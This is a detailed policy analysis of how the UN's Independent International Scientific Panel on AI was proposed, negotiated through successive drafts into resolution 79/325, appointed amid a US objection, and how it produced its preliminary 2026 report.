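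### The case for doing it at the UN

The Advisory Body gave two main reasons for a UN panel. The first was that companies with expensive AI laboratories know far more than everyone else. The second was that so much is published about AI that policymakers struggle to separate hype from reality, which gives the largest companies an advantage. The body also hoped that the panel would be a "safe harbour" where researchers from rival countries and companies could exchange ideas.

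The interim report's access arrangements would have been more useful than a safe harbour for learning what companies keep secret. A company researcher may be willing to talk at a UN meeting, but her employer still decides what she can disclose.

The other reason was that most countries had no part in the main discussions about AI. The Advisory Body looked at seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
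- the G20's AI principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- GPAI's ministerial declaration (2022);
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024).

Only the seven members of the G7 were party to all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 members were party to none.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
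|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The Advisory Body's choice of initiatives makes the gap look larger than it was. The G7 and G20 are small groups, so most countries could not have joined their statements. The Advisory Body also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI, which involved far more countries. But the regional pattern is too strong to be explained by the choice of initiatives alone.

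The absence of 118 countries from the seven initiatives is a better argument for a UN forum than for a UN panel. Most of the initiatives are statements of principle, and countries outside them can still read the published science. A panel of 50 people also could not include someone from each of the 118 countries. It could give them a review of the evidence written with the help of experts from several poorer countries, and some say in the subjects it covered.

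A permanent home at the UN would also have been more stable than a series of summits, where the endorsing countries changed from one to the next. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement.

### One part of a set

The Advisory Body designed the panel to work with its other proposals, and three of them mattered most.

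The second recommendation was a policy dialogue, in which governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. The panel's yearly survey of risks would help set the agenda, and participants would discuss its reports "as appropriate". The Advisory Body compared the link between the panel and the dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conferences. The proposed link was weaker, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries before their negotiators use them, while delegates to the AI dialogue would have been free to reject the panel's findings.

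The third recommendation was an exchange for technical standards. By the Advisory Body's count, the number of AI standards from the main international organisations had grown from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, but the organisations had not agreed on definitions of terms such as "fairness" and "safety". Members of the panel would work with standards bodies, companies and civil society to keep a register of definitions and find gaps in the standards. This would have given the panel's work a practical use, but it would also have taken more of its volunteer members' time and involved them in writing rules.

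The advisory body recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to link all its proposals. Together with agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the office would supply the panel's staff. The remaining recommendations, on a training network, data and a global fund, were mainly meant to help poorer countries use AI. The panel's findings would inform the training network.

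If governments rejected the office, the panel would need staff from elsewhere. Without the dialogue, it would have no regular audience of governments. The Advisory Body did not rank its recommendations or explain how the panel could work without the other bodies. This was risky because governments usually negotiate such proposals one at a time.

### What governments put in the Global Digital Compact

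UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024) notes that Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact. The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, already included an International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel would report every six months, warn governments early of dangers, and help to develop common definitions and methods of assessment. The final recommendation came more than five months later, so it cannot have been the source of this proposal. The six-month reporting interval suggests that the drafters used the interim report.

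ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and conflict, had the opposite concern to the United States. It complained that the draft paired its calls for state action with non-governmental bodies such as the panel, and lacked forums where governments would have to answer for their conduct. The criticism was fair about accountability, but a scientific panel would not have provided it.

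The panel's duties shrank over the next three months. By 26 June, the United Nations' second revision had replaced the six-monthly reports with annual ones and dropped the early warnings. Under that revision, the dialogue "would be informed by" the panel's reports. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, removed the fixed reporting interval and provided only that the dialogue "could be informed by" the panel's work. The final text dropped that phrase. The United States wanted changes in this direction, but the drafts do not show which governments asked for them.

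The General Assembly adopted the Compact without a vote on 22 September, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The United States thus accepted a panel it had called premature that spring. Governments promised to create a multidisciplinary, independent panel within the UN, with balanced geographic representation, to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities and draw on existing research networks. These commitments matched the Advisory Body's recommendation in principle.

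| Design choice | Interim report, December 2023 | Recommendation 1, September 2024 | Compact, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Open | Governments and individuals nominate; the Secretary-General probably chooses | Open, but with geographic balance |
| Who sets the questions | Open | A steering committee | Open |
| Who approves the text | Open; experts lead the process | The panel; the steering committee reviews its work | Open |
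| Scope | AI's future directions and implications | Capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Impacts, risks and opportunities |
| Frequency | "Say every six months" | Yearly, with quarterly digests and ad hoc reports | Open |
| Access to company information | Arrangements with companies | No special access | No special access |
| Money | Open | Unpaid members; source of other funds open | Open |

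Governments left the panel's size, its term, the nomination process, the steering committee and all three kinds of report out of the Compact. Some of these omissions were reasonable, since the Compact covered all of digital policy and could not be expected to set out one panel's working methods. But promising a yearly report would have taken only a few words, and negotiators had removed that promise in July.

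Governments also changed the other proposals. They kept the policy dialogue but didn't set how often it would meet. The Compact called on standards organisations to work together, but didn't create the proposed standards exchange, which would have had seats for panel members. Governments asked the Secretary-General to propose an office for digital technology in general, based on the technology envoy's office, rather than one for AI. The April draft had set a target of $100 million for the fund at launch, but by July governments were only inviting the Secretary-General to develop options for financing. Money was a key point of discussion throughout the talks, according to the South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025).

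Governments asked the president of the General Assembly to appoint two facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, for talks on the panel's terms. The talks ended on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325).

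## How did the General Assembly turn the recommendation into a panel?

UN members worked out the panel's rules in New York between January and August 2025. They disagreed mainly about whether governments should have a standing body alongside the scientists, as they do in the IPCC. The draft of 15 May included one, but members removed it in the next draft, on 4 June. The General Assembly adopted the final rules on 26 August as resolution 79/325. The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 experts, the Assembly appoints them, and governments do not approve their reports.

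### From elements paper to resolution

The president of the General Assembly chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, prepared each draft, listened to governments' objections and rewrote it. The official calendar, the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), shows that governments went through the zero draft five times in April and May and the first revision three times in the second half of May.

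| Text | Date in 2025 | Who chooses the experts | Role of governments | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper | 28 February | Open nominations, which a selection committee oversees | No standing body | Assessments at least yearly; early warnings |
| Zero draft | 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts | Assembly elects 40 advisers | One annual report |
| Rev1 | 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 experts | "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year | Annual report and thematic briefs |
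| Rev2 | 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40 | Assembly appoints them and holds one session a year with the panel | Report is "non-prescriptive"; disclosure of interests encouraged |
| Rev3 | 24 June | The same, but no more than two of one nationality and no UN employees | Up to two sessions a year | Military AI excluded; disclosure required |
| Rev4 | 17 July | Limit of two applies to affiliation, not nationality | As in Rev3 | Governments to negotiate a declaration on AI governance |
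| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August | Limit of two applies to both; "due consideration" for governments' nominees | As in Rev3 | Consultations on "common understandings" replace the declaration |

### What developing countries asked for

The strongest demand for an IPCC-style panel came from the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China. Macron's 2018 proposal had invoked the IPCC but not adopted its membership model, which the Group wanted. On 19 February the Group of 77 (2025) called for a model "akin to the IPCC". Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists would contribute to working groups.

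The Group also wanted yearly reports, quarterly digests and special reports, much as the Advisory Body had recommended. The Group went further by asking that the panel be able to commission studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries.

Nine days later, the facilitators summarised the first consultations in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The paper proposed independent experts and a selection committee to oversee open nominations, but no plenary. It did not specify who would sit on the committee. On 14 March the Group of 77 (2025) "strongly" rejected the committee, arguing that it was unnecessary because member states would elect the bureau and set criteria would govern the choice of scientists.

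The Group defended its structure as a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility, much as Pouget and his co-authors had defended a role for governments in a UN report. Countries with few AI researchers also had reason to fear that selecting experts on merit alone would favour rich countries. But a plenary would have given every government a seat, including those that wanted to control the experts. Iran argued in August that member states must keep firm authority over the selection.

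Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc in the negotiations, later described a more modest demand. He wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted only a "tenuous link" through which governments could offer administrative and governance guidance, and a greater role in nominating experts. He said the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

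The Group's statements from February and March are better evidence of what it first wanted. Oweke's account may describe what it would later accept, though a negotiator also has reason to present his side's demands as moderate. His description of the North is easier to confirm. The European Union told the Assembly in August that scientific independence had been its priority from the start. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that many Western states preferred an independent, expert-led process, while the Global South emphasized sovereignty.

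Both sides wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies and UN agencies. Oweke explains that agencies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for shrinking donations. They lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates, sometimes to each other's detriment, and offer advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide administrative and logistical support but stay out of the panel's decisions.

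The drafts support his account. The zero draft named the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO as sources of secretariat support. Rev2 named no agency, and Rev3 referred to an inter-agency working group instead, so that no single office would control the panel.

### Two committees, then one panel

The zero draft divided the panel into two committees, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to define research areas, set up working groups and oversee everything the panel produced. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, whose members would join the working groups and contribute to the reports.

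Under the draft quoted by the business organisation ICC (2025), the advisers would have been individuals serving "in their personal capacity" for three years, renewable once. They would have needed expertise in AI or a related field. Governments often campaign for candidates in UN elections, and an adviser seeking a second term would have needed their votes, so ICC was optimistic to think these rules would ensure impartial work.

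The zero draft also asked for assessments of AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" (quoted in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). "Capabilities" was later dropped from the list, which probably matters little, since scientists can hardly assess a model's risks without describing what it can do. Dropping the elements paper's early warnings matters more, because the UN Panel may warn governments in a thematic brief but has no duty to watch for sudden changes.

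In Rev1, the facilitators merged the two committees into one 40-member panel and added a separate body for governments, the Plenary on AI. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the Plenary as a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and provide input.

An Independent Appointment Committee would have chosen the panel's members. The Plenary would have elected ten of the committee's members from governments' nominees, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten. If the committee had decided by majority vote, neither group of ten could have chosen the panel's members alone.

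Rev1 was the closest the talks came to the Group of 77's request, but its Plenary was much weaker than the IPCC's. In CADE's summary, the Plenary has no power to approve reports. A government could have objected there to a chapter on facial recognition, for example, but the panel could have kept the chapter unchanged. Governments would have had more lasting influence through the appointment committee, because they would have controlled half of it and scientists hoping to be reappointed would have known that.

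### Rev2 and the end of the Plenary

On 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent governments a second revision that drew on the governments' edits and on "bridging proposals" for the points still in dispute. Under this draft, the Secretary-General would launch an open call and recommend "a closed list of forty members" for the UN General Assembly to appoint. Governments could accept or reject the whole list but could not replace a candidate they disliked. The draft had neither a Plenary nor an appointment committee.

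This was an uneven compromise. Developing countries did not get the standing body they had wanted. In return, the Assembly would appoint the panel's members, the Secretary-General would give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and others, and the panel would hear governments' views once a year.

Rev2 also described the annual report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", the same restriction the IPCC observes. This left less room for the reports on governance gaps that both the Advisory Body and the Group of 77 had wanted.

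The draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, so a scientist with shares in an AI company could have kept quiet about them without breaking a rule.

CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) observed that Rev2 had less detail on the panel and the Global Dialogue than earlier drafts. Oweke attributes the final resolution's vagueness to political expediency, because governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles. The IPCC's plenary sets the rules for how authors prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. The facilitators removed the Plenary from the AI draft without assigning anyone else to write such rules.

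### Civil society outside the negotiations

By the time Rev2 appeared, civil society groups had few ways to influence the text. In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, Rahimi-Midani (2025) complained that governments had invited civil society, universities, industry and affected communities only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The official calendar lists a consultation on 18 February and an information session on 2 April. It lists no further meetings with outside groups before governments removed the Plenary and rewrote the selection process.

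Several organisations had sent detailed suggestions after the April session in the *Joint Letter on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* (2025), published by the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. The letter is dated 8 April, before the first revision, so it could not address the new selection process.

According to Rahimi-Midani, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 warned that the panel and the Dialogue risked merely symbolic inclusion unless governments explicitly based them on human rights and gender equity. The criticism fits Rev2, which made human rights a topic for the Dialogue but did not mention them in the panel's mandate. Rev2 also provided for gender balance among the panel's members and leaders, but not for any study of how AI affects women. The final resolution has the same gap.

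The new selection process let people outside government nominate themselves through an open call, as the Advisory Body had recommended. This gave independent researchers a better route onto the panel than the Advisory Committee elections in the zero draft would have, though it doesn't address the complaint about closed talks.

### Tighter rules in June and July

Rev3 of the UN General Assembly draft fixed some of Rev2's weaknesses. It required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and to keep disclosing them if appointed. It barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. It also let the panel form working groups and consult outside experts informally, which would help its 40 members cover a very broad subject.

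The draft did not define which interests should disqualify a candidate or who would check the disclosures. A candidate could therefore declare a senior job at an AI company and still be eligible.

Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the explicit exclusion of military AI as one of Rev3's main additions. Rev2 had only recalled that the Global Digital Compact dealt with the non-military domain. Russia welcomed the exclusion at the adoption meeting and argued that existing forums, including a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, already covered military uses.

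This boundary will be hard to apply to general-purpose models. A system that finds flaws in software can help a hospital secure its network or help an army attack one. The panel can presumably assess this capability and its civilian effects, but not how armed forces use it.

Rev4, the UN General Assembly draft of 17 July, moved away from national representation. It limited the panel to two people from the same organisation, instead of two from the same country. It also removed the "due consideration" for governments' nominations and asked the Secretary-General to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) described a new plan for governments to negotiate a declaration on AI governance as the most substantial change.

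### How the silence procedure failed

UN negotiators often use a silence procedure to close a deal without another meeting. The chair circulates a text with a deadline, and if nobody objects in time, the text counts as agreed. The procedure spares governments from endorsing a compromise openly, but it gives a single delegation considerable power, because one objection is enough to "break silence" and reopen the talks.

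The facilitators had hoped to begin a silence procedure soon after a meeting on 11 June, but they needed two more drafts first. On 17 July, they placed Rev4 under silence until 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025).

At least one delegation almost certainly objected to Rev4 during the silence procedure. The blog post *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) reproduces a UN document list that includes a fifth revision dated 1 August, and the adopted resolution differs from Rev4 on points that mattered to governments. No delegation said at the adoption meeting that it had objected.

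The first difference was in the rules for selecting experts. The UN General Assembly restored the limit of two experts per nationality, kept the limit of two per affiliation, and restored "due consideration to nominations from Member States". Rev2 and Rev3 had extended that consideration to "other nominations", so the final text favoured governments more on this point than any of the three previous revisions.

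Negotiators also weakened the outcome of the Global Dialogue, the yearly meeting at which the panel would present its report. Under Rev3, the Dialogue was to lead to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and under Rev4, to a negotiated declaration that companies and other groups could endorse. Under the adopted resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls this the most significant change from Rev4 and reports that the earlier plan for a resolution had been contentious.

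The Group of 77 had wanted more influence over nominations and a clear outcome from the Dialogue. It gained influence over nominations but lost the clear outcome, and the governments' statements suggest that this was a trade. The United States objected even to the weaker wording on common understandings, which it considered unnecessary and inconsistent with frank discussion. It therefore plausibly opposed the declaration, but there is no evidence that it broke silence or acted alone.

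The weaker outcome gave the panel some protection from government pressure but made its audience less certain. If the Dialogue had produced a negotiated text every few years, governments would have had a regular reason to use the panel's evidence, much as climate negotiators use the IPCC's, but also more reason to pressure the authors.

### What the Assembly adopted

The president of the General Assembly submitted the final draft, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, though not every government supported all of it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, Argentina dissociated itself from the entire resolution, and the United States from the references to gender and to the UN's development goals. The European Union said it was "not entirely satisfied", after talks that had been tougher than it expected.

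The Group of 77 (2025), for which Kenya had negotiated, joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it was willing to compromise on its priorities. Iran complained more bluntly that the resolution largely disregarded the Group's requests for a plenary, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for experts from developing countries.

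| Design choice | Group of 77, February and March 2025 | Rev1, May 2025 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Member states elect the bureau; scientists chosen on merit | A committee, half of it elected by governments | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who sets the questions | Open; the IPCC is the model | Open; the Plenary provides input | The panel, within its mandate |
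| Who approves the text | Open; the IPCC is the model | Open; the Plenary discusses the work | Open; no step for government approval |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and governance | Opportunities, risks and impacts | The same, but only for non-military AI |
| Frequency | Yearly reports, quarterly digests and special reports | Yearly report and thematic briefs | Yearly report and thematic briefs |
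| Access to company information | Open | Open | No special access |
| Money | Source open; full transparency | UN agencies support the secretariat; otherwise open | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly on the panel's work and hear governments' views, but the resolution does not require the panel to act on those views.

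Funding is the weakest part of the panel's design. The Secretary-General must find staff "within existing resources and mandates". States, companies, foundations and others may make voluntary contributions, which must be disclosed publicly. The disclosure requirement gave the Group of 77 some of the financial transparency it had requested in March, but the panel has no guaranteed income.

Just before the adoption, the Secretariat told the Assembly that the activities it could price would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. Those figures excluded travel for members and experts, which it expected voluntary contributions to cover. It could not estimate other costs until someone decided when, where and how the panel would meet, so governments created the panel before working out its full cost. The Secretariat's figures were a tiny fraction of what Brookings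 thought a new international body needs, though the two estimates cover different things.

### The American objection and the February vote

The United States hardened its position within a month of the adoption. In August it had opposed global governance of AI but described the panel as a non-binding, independent scientific process. At a UN Security Council debate on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, the official who had explained why the United States joined GPAI in 2020, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue.

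According to CSIS, this opposition arose because the Trump administration thought international rules would slow innovation and obstruct the spread of American values. The administration also feared Chinese influence in the bodies that wrote those rules, and it preferred to set standards by exporting American chips, models and other technology. These views help explain the later opposition but not its timing, because the administration's AI Action Plan had already made much of this argument in July, before the United States joined the consensus on the panel.

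The Secretary-General announced his list on 4 February 2026. It included two Americans and two Germans, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the recommendation, although it had wanted a different selection process.

The United States then requested a recorded vote on the appointments. On 12 February the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt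 to regulate or stifle" technologies important to economic and strategic competition.

The American objection misdescribed the panel, which reviews published research, cannot regulate anyone and may not prescribe policy. The objection was slightly stronger against the Dialogue, where governments were due to seek common understandings on AI governance, but those would not bind the United States either. A better American argument would be that official reports can influence regulators even when they contain no recommendations. This is true, but that influence is also the main reason for writing such reports.

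Ukraine supported the panel and aligned itself with a European Union statement welcoming it, but abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia. It said he had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which it regarded as a potential conflict of interest. Because the vote was on the whole list, Ukraine could not oppose him without also opposing the other 39 experts. Mexico regretted that a vote on the list had taken place at all.

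### Independence gained and lost

The panel gained the most independence in writing its reports, which is where the IPCC has the least. Governments have no right to change a sentence of the panel's reports, delay them or withhold approval. Even Rev1 would have given governments a permanent body for commenting. The final arrangement is closer to what Guterres's Advisory Body recommended, but more radical in omitting the steering committee.

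The selection process is less independent, despite the open call. The resolution lets the Secretary-General assemble the entire list, whereas an appointment committee would have divided the choice between the Secretary-General and governments. The Assembly's vote adds political approval without much scrutiny of individual candidates. In August, the United Kingdom insisted that the nationality limit created no "country slots" and gave no delegation a role in designating members. Its insistence suggests that some governments might understand the rule differently.

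According to the United Nations, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the Secretary-General made his recommendation. The facilitators had removed these three bodies from the text in June. Reviewing applications is ordinary and necessary administrative work, but it can influence the panel's views more than logistical support does.

Governments broadly agreed that the panel should be protected from company influence, but the protections are weaker than that agreement suggests. Oweke counts four members whose primary jobs are at large American technology companies. The limit of two members per affiliation prevents one company from dominating the panel, but there is no cap on industry's total share, which Morse, Trager and Lall had proposed. Companies may also donate money to support the panel's work. Publishing these gifts would let outsiders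 notice conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not forbid such conflicts.

The panel has no rules of procedure, so its members can settle some of this themselves. After the February vote, the United Kingdom urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China asked them to treat capacity-building in developing countries as a "core issue". The panel can consider both requests and remain independent, but it needs to explain its choices to readers.

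Governments will have another chance to change the panel before its first members finish their terms in February 2029. The resolution lets the Assembly reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. The Group of 77 opposed such a review of the panel in March 2025, but it could now use one to ask for a plenary again. The United States could use it to argue for closing the panel.

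## What has the UN panel's first year shown about the disputed choices?

In four months, the UN Panel's 40 members agreed on a broad report that no government had to approve. The panel had no published rules of procedure, no guaranteed income and apparently no outside review. It first met on 3 March 2026, released a preliminary report on 1 July and presented it at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

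The first year provides very little evidence for judging the panel's design. The panel has not yet produced a full annual report, its members have not come up for reappointment, and legislators have had only a few months to use its findings. The year shows more about how the panel filled the gaps in its founding resolution.

### What "preliminary" meant

Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that the panel did not have enough time to write a comprehensive report, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. The members met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April, and held more than 60 meetings online. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch that they had written the text in "about a month and a half", according to the United Nations. The figures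 they used went up to May.

The United Nations' *FAQ* still describes the July document as the panel's "inaugural annual report", but Bengio promised the first annual report for 2027. Calling the document preliminary let the panel report in Geneva as scheduled and postpone the full assessment.

Members could comment on each other's drafts, but neither co-chair described a round of outside review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes wider consultation with external experts as a next step. The IPCC's two rounds of outside review would have taken up all the time between the panel's first meeting and publication.

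There seems to have been little time to check the text. The reference list includes one OECD volume on education three times under different numbers, and the disclaimer calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". These slips are harmless, but outside reviewers might have found more serious errors.

Speed also had a clear benefit. The report has a box on Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, so governments could read about it within three months of the announcement.

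The panel saved time by using existing assessments. It took one of its main messages, that governments must often decide before the evidence is complete, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chairs. This was sensible, and the founding resolution asks for a synthesis of existing research. But the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

### Who wrote the rules?

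The General Assembly's resolution set no working procedures, so the members wrote their own. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expected the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to draw them up, but by Bengio's account, the panel as a whole made the main choices. It chose to have seven working groups, and members ranked the ones they wanted to join. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from every working group, handled urgent decisions. Any member could attend any meeting.

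In Madrid the members also agreed on what to do if one of them rejected a conclusion. Each would read the finished text and decide whether to sign it, and in the end none refused. A refusal would not have stopped publication, but the report would have recorded the disagreement at the end.

This rule prevents a single expert from blocking the report, much as the Bletchley rules did for governments' nominees. It handles smaller disputes less well. An economist on the panel who accepts everything except one sentence about job losses will probably sign, and readers won't learn that she objected.

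Ressa acknowledged a drawback of consensus when she told the Assembly that the members had worked towards a middle position, so governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Tucker and colleagues object that the report smooths over disagreement, although the panel's mandate was to document it as well as consensus. They are right about disagreements between members, which the report does not attribute or explain. The report is more open about uncertainty, and lists seven areas in which the panel could not draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and economy-wide productivity.

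Neither the report, which describes the drafting process in two short paragraphs, nor the UN's FAQ includes the rules. Outsiders know how the panel would handle a dissent mainly because the European Union asked and Bengio answered. At the same meeting, the United Kingdom asked whether the panel would publish its methodology and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. The UK government had set a precedent by publishing the procedures for Bengio's other report three months after the Bletchley summit.

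### Four members from large technology companies

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members hold their main posts at large US technology companies. He notes that some of those companies have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. The Oxford proposal of 2025 would have allowed experts from such companies to join working groups but kept them off the committee that wrote the annual report. By that standard, the role of company experts in the main conclusions matters more than their number.

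Ressa told the Assembly that, in addition to the disclosures the resolution requires, the panel strictly limited who could attend its meetings or see its documents. As UN experts, members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These safeguards could stop an employer from dictating a paragraph, but they don't remove a member's financial interest in the employer's success. The public also cannot see the disclosures.

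Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts the forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the first approach for the UN Panel, together with a committee that could exclude members from particular discussions. Even the IPCC's confidential system would be an improvement, because someone other than the expert with the conflict would have a defined duty to judge it.

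The text shows no sign that the four members shaped it to favor their employers. The panel warned that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability, and that companies set most of the existing rules for AI themselves. But outsiders cannot tell what the members left out.

A panel without company employees could still have members assessing their own research. The reference list includes work by several members, including Bengio, the computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology. A panel of leading researchers can hardly avoid citing its own members, but it could adopt and publish a rule that someone else must assess their work.

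### Who pays, and who runs the office?

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private American donor, gave the panel money or help in kind. The secretariat wrote in the preliminary report that the panel could not have done its work without this support. It did not publish the amounts or any conditions attached to the support. At the June briefing Bengio asked governments to pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid, which suggests that the panel did not have the money for them.

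Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth support a panel that warns about concentrated power. (Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's coauthors, served on the Advisory Body that recommended the panel.) They propose a common pool of money, so that nobody could connect a donor with a particular report. A pool would help with that problem, but someone would still have to put money into it every year.

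According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office. That office, under Amandeep Singh Gill, now coordinates the secretariat and supplies all the staff listed for coordination, fundraising and communications. The nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. Three people from United Nations University helped draft and edit the report and answered to the panel on its content.

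The United Nations states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. The arrangement for the three drafters supports this. However, the panel wrote that governments, scientists and developers need a more continuous forum, and it called a UN-based platform "one promising option". It may have reached that view independently, but a panel with a UN secretariat should give its reasons when it finds that the UN would make a good host.

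### Governments without a veto

Governments could not change the report, but they could tell the panel what they wanted. Their requests conflicted. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China also hoped for practical recommendations. India aligned itself with the Group's statement but warned the panel against prescribing policy, and Russia wanted the panel not to cover military uses.

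Bengio said the panel made no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it. At the launch, an AFP journalist suggested that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science to little effect. Bengio answered that facts become distorted when people mix them with preferences. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

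The panel mostly kept to this, although its remark about a UN platform comes close to a recommendation. The resolution lets the panel choose its own subjects within its mandate, but the panel also wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". If the panel routinely accepts such tasks, governments could regain some of the influence over the agenda that they gave up in 2025.

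So far there is little evidence of that. The European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs. Its list included the environment and child safety, two of the three subjects that the panel put first in July. But Ressa told the Assembly that the members had already discussed both.

### Seven domains or safety alone?

The panel divided its findings into seven domains, as the United Nations (2026) lists them:

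- AI science, advances and trajectories;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic implications;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

This breadth left little room for each subject. The main text is 36 pages, and the chapter on the economy takes up at most two, though other chapters also touch on economic questions. A panel that dealt only with safety could have used those pages to explain, for instance, how well current methods detect deception by AI systems.

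A narrower panel would have had fewer supporters. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing). Several participants in a later Brookings discussion welcomed the report because it extended the UN's work on AI beyond capacity-building to safety.

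People still disagreed about the panel's priorities despite its broad mandate. India had asked the panel to give opportunities as much attention as risks. Tucker and colleagues thought the panel emphasised the most advanced models and catastrophic risks, and gave much less space to the everyday harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. The panel did not explain how it ranked its subjects, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from members' interests.

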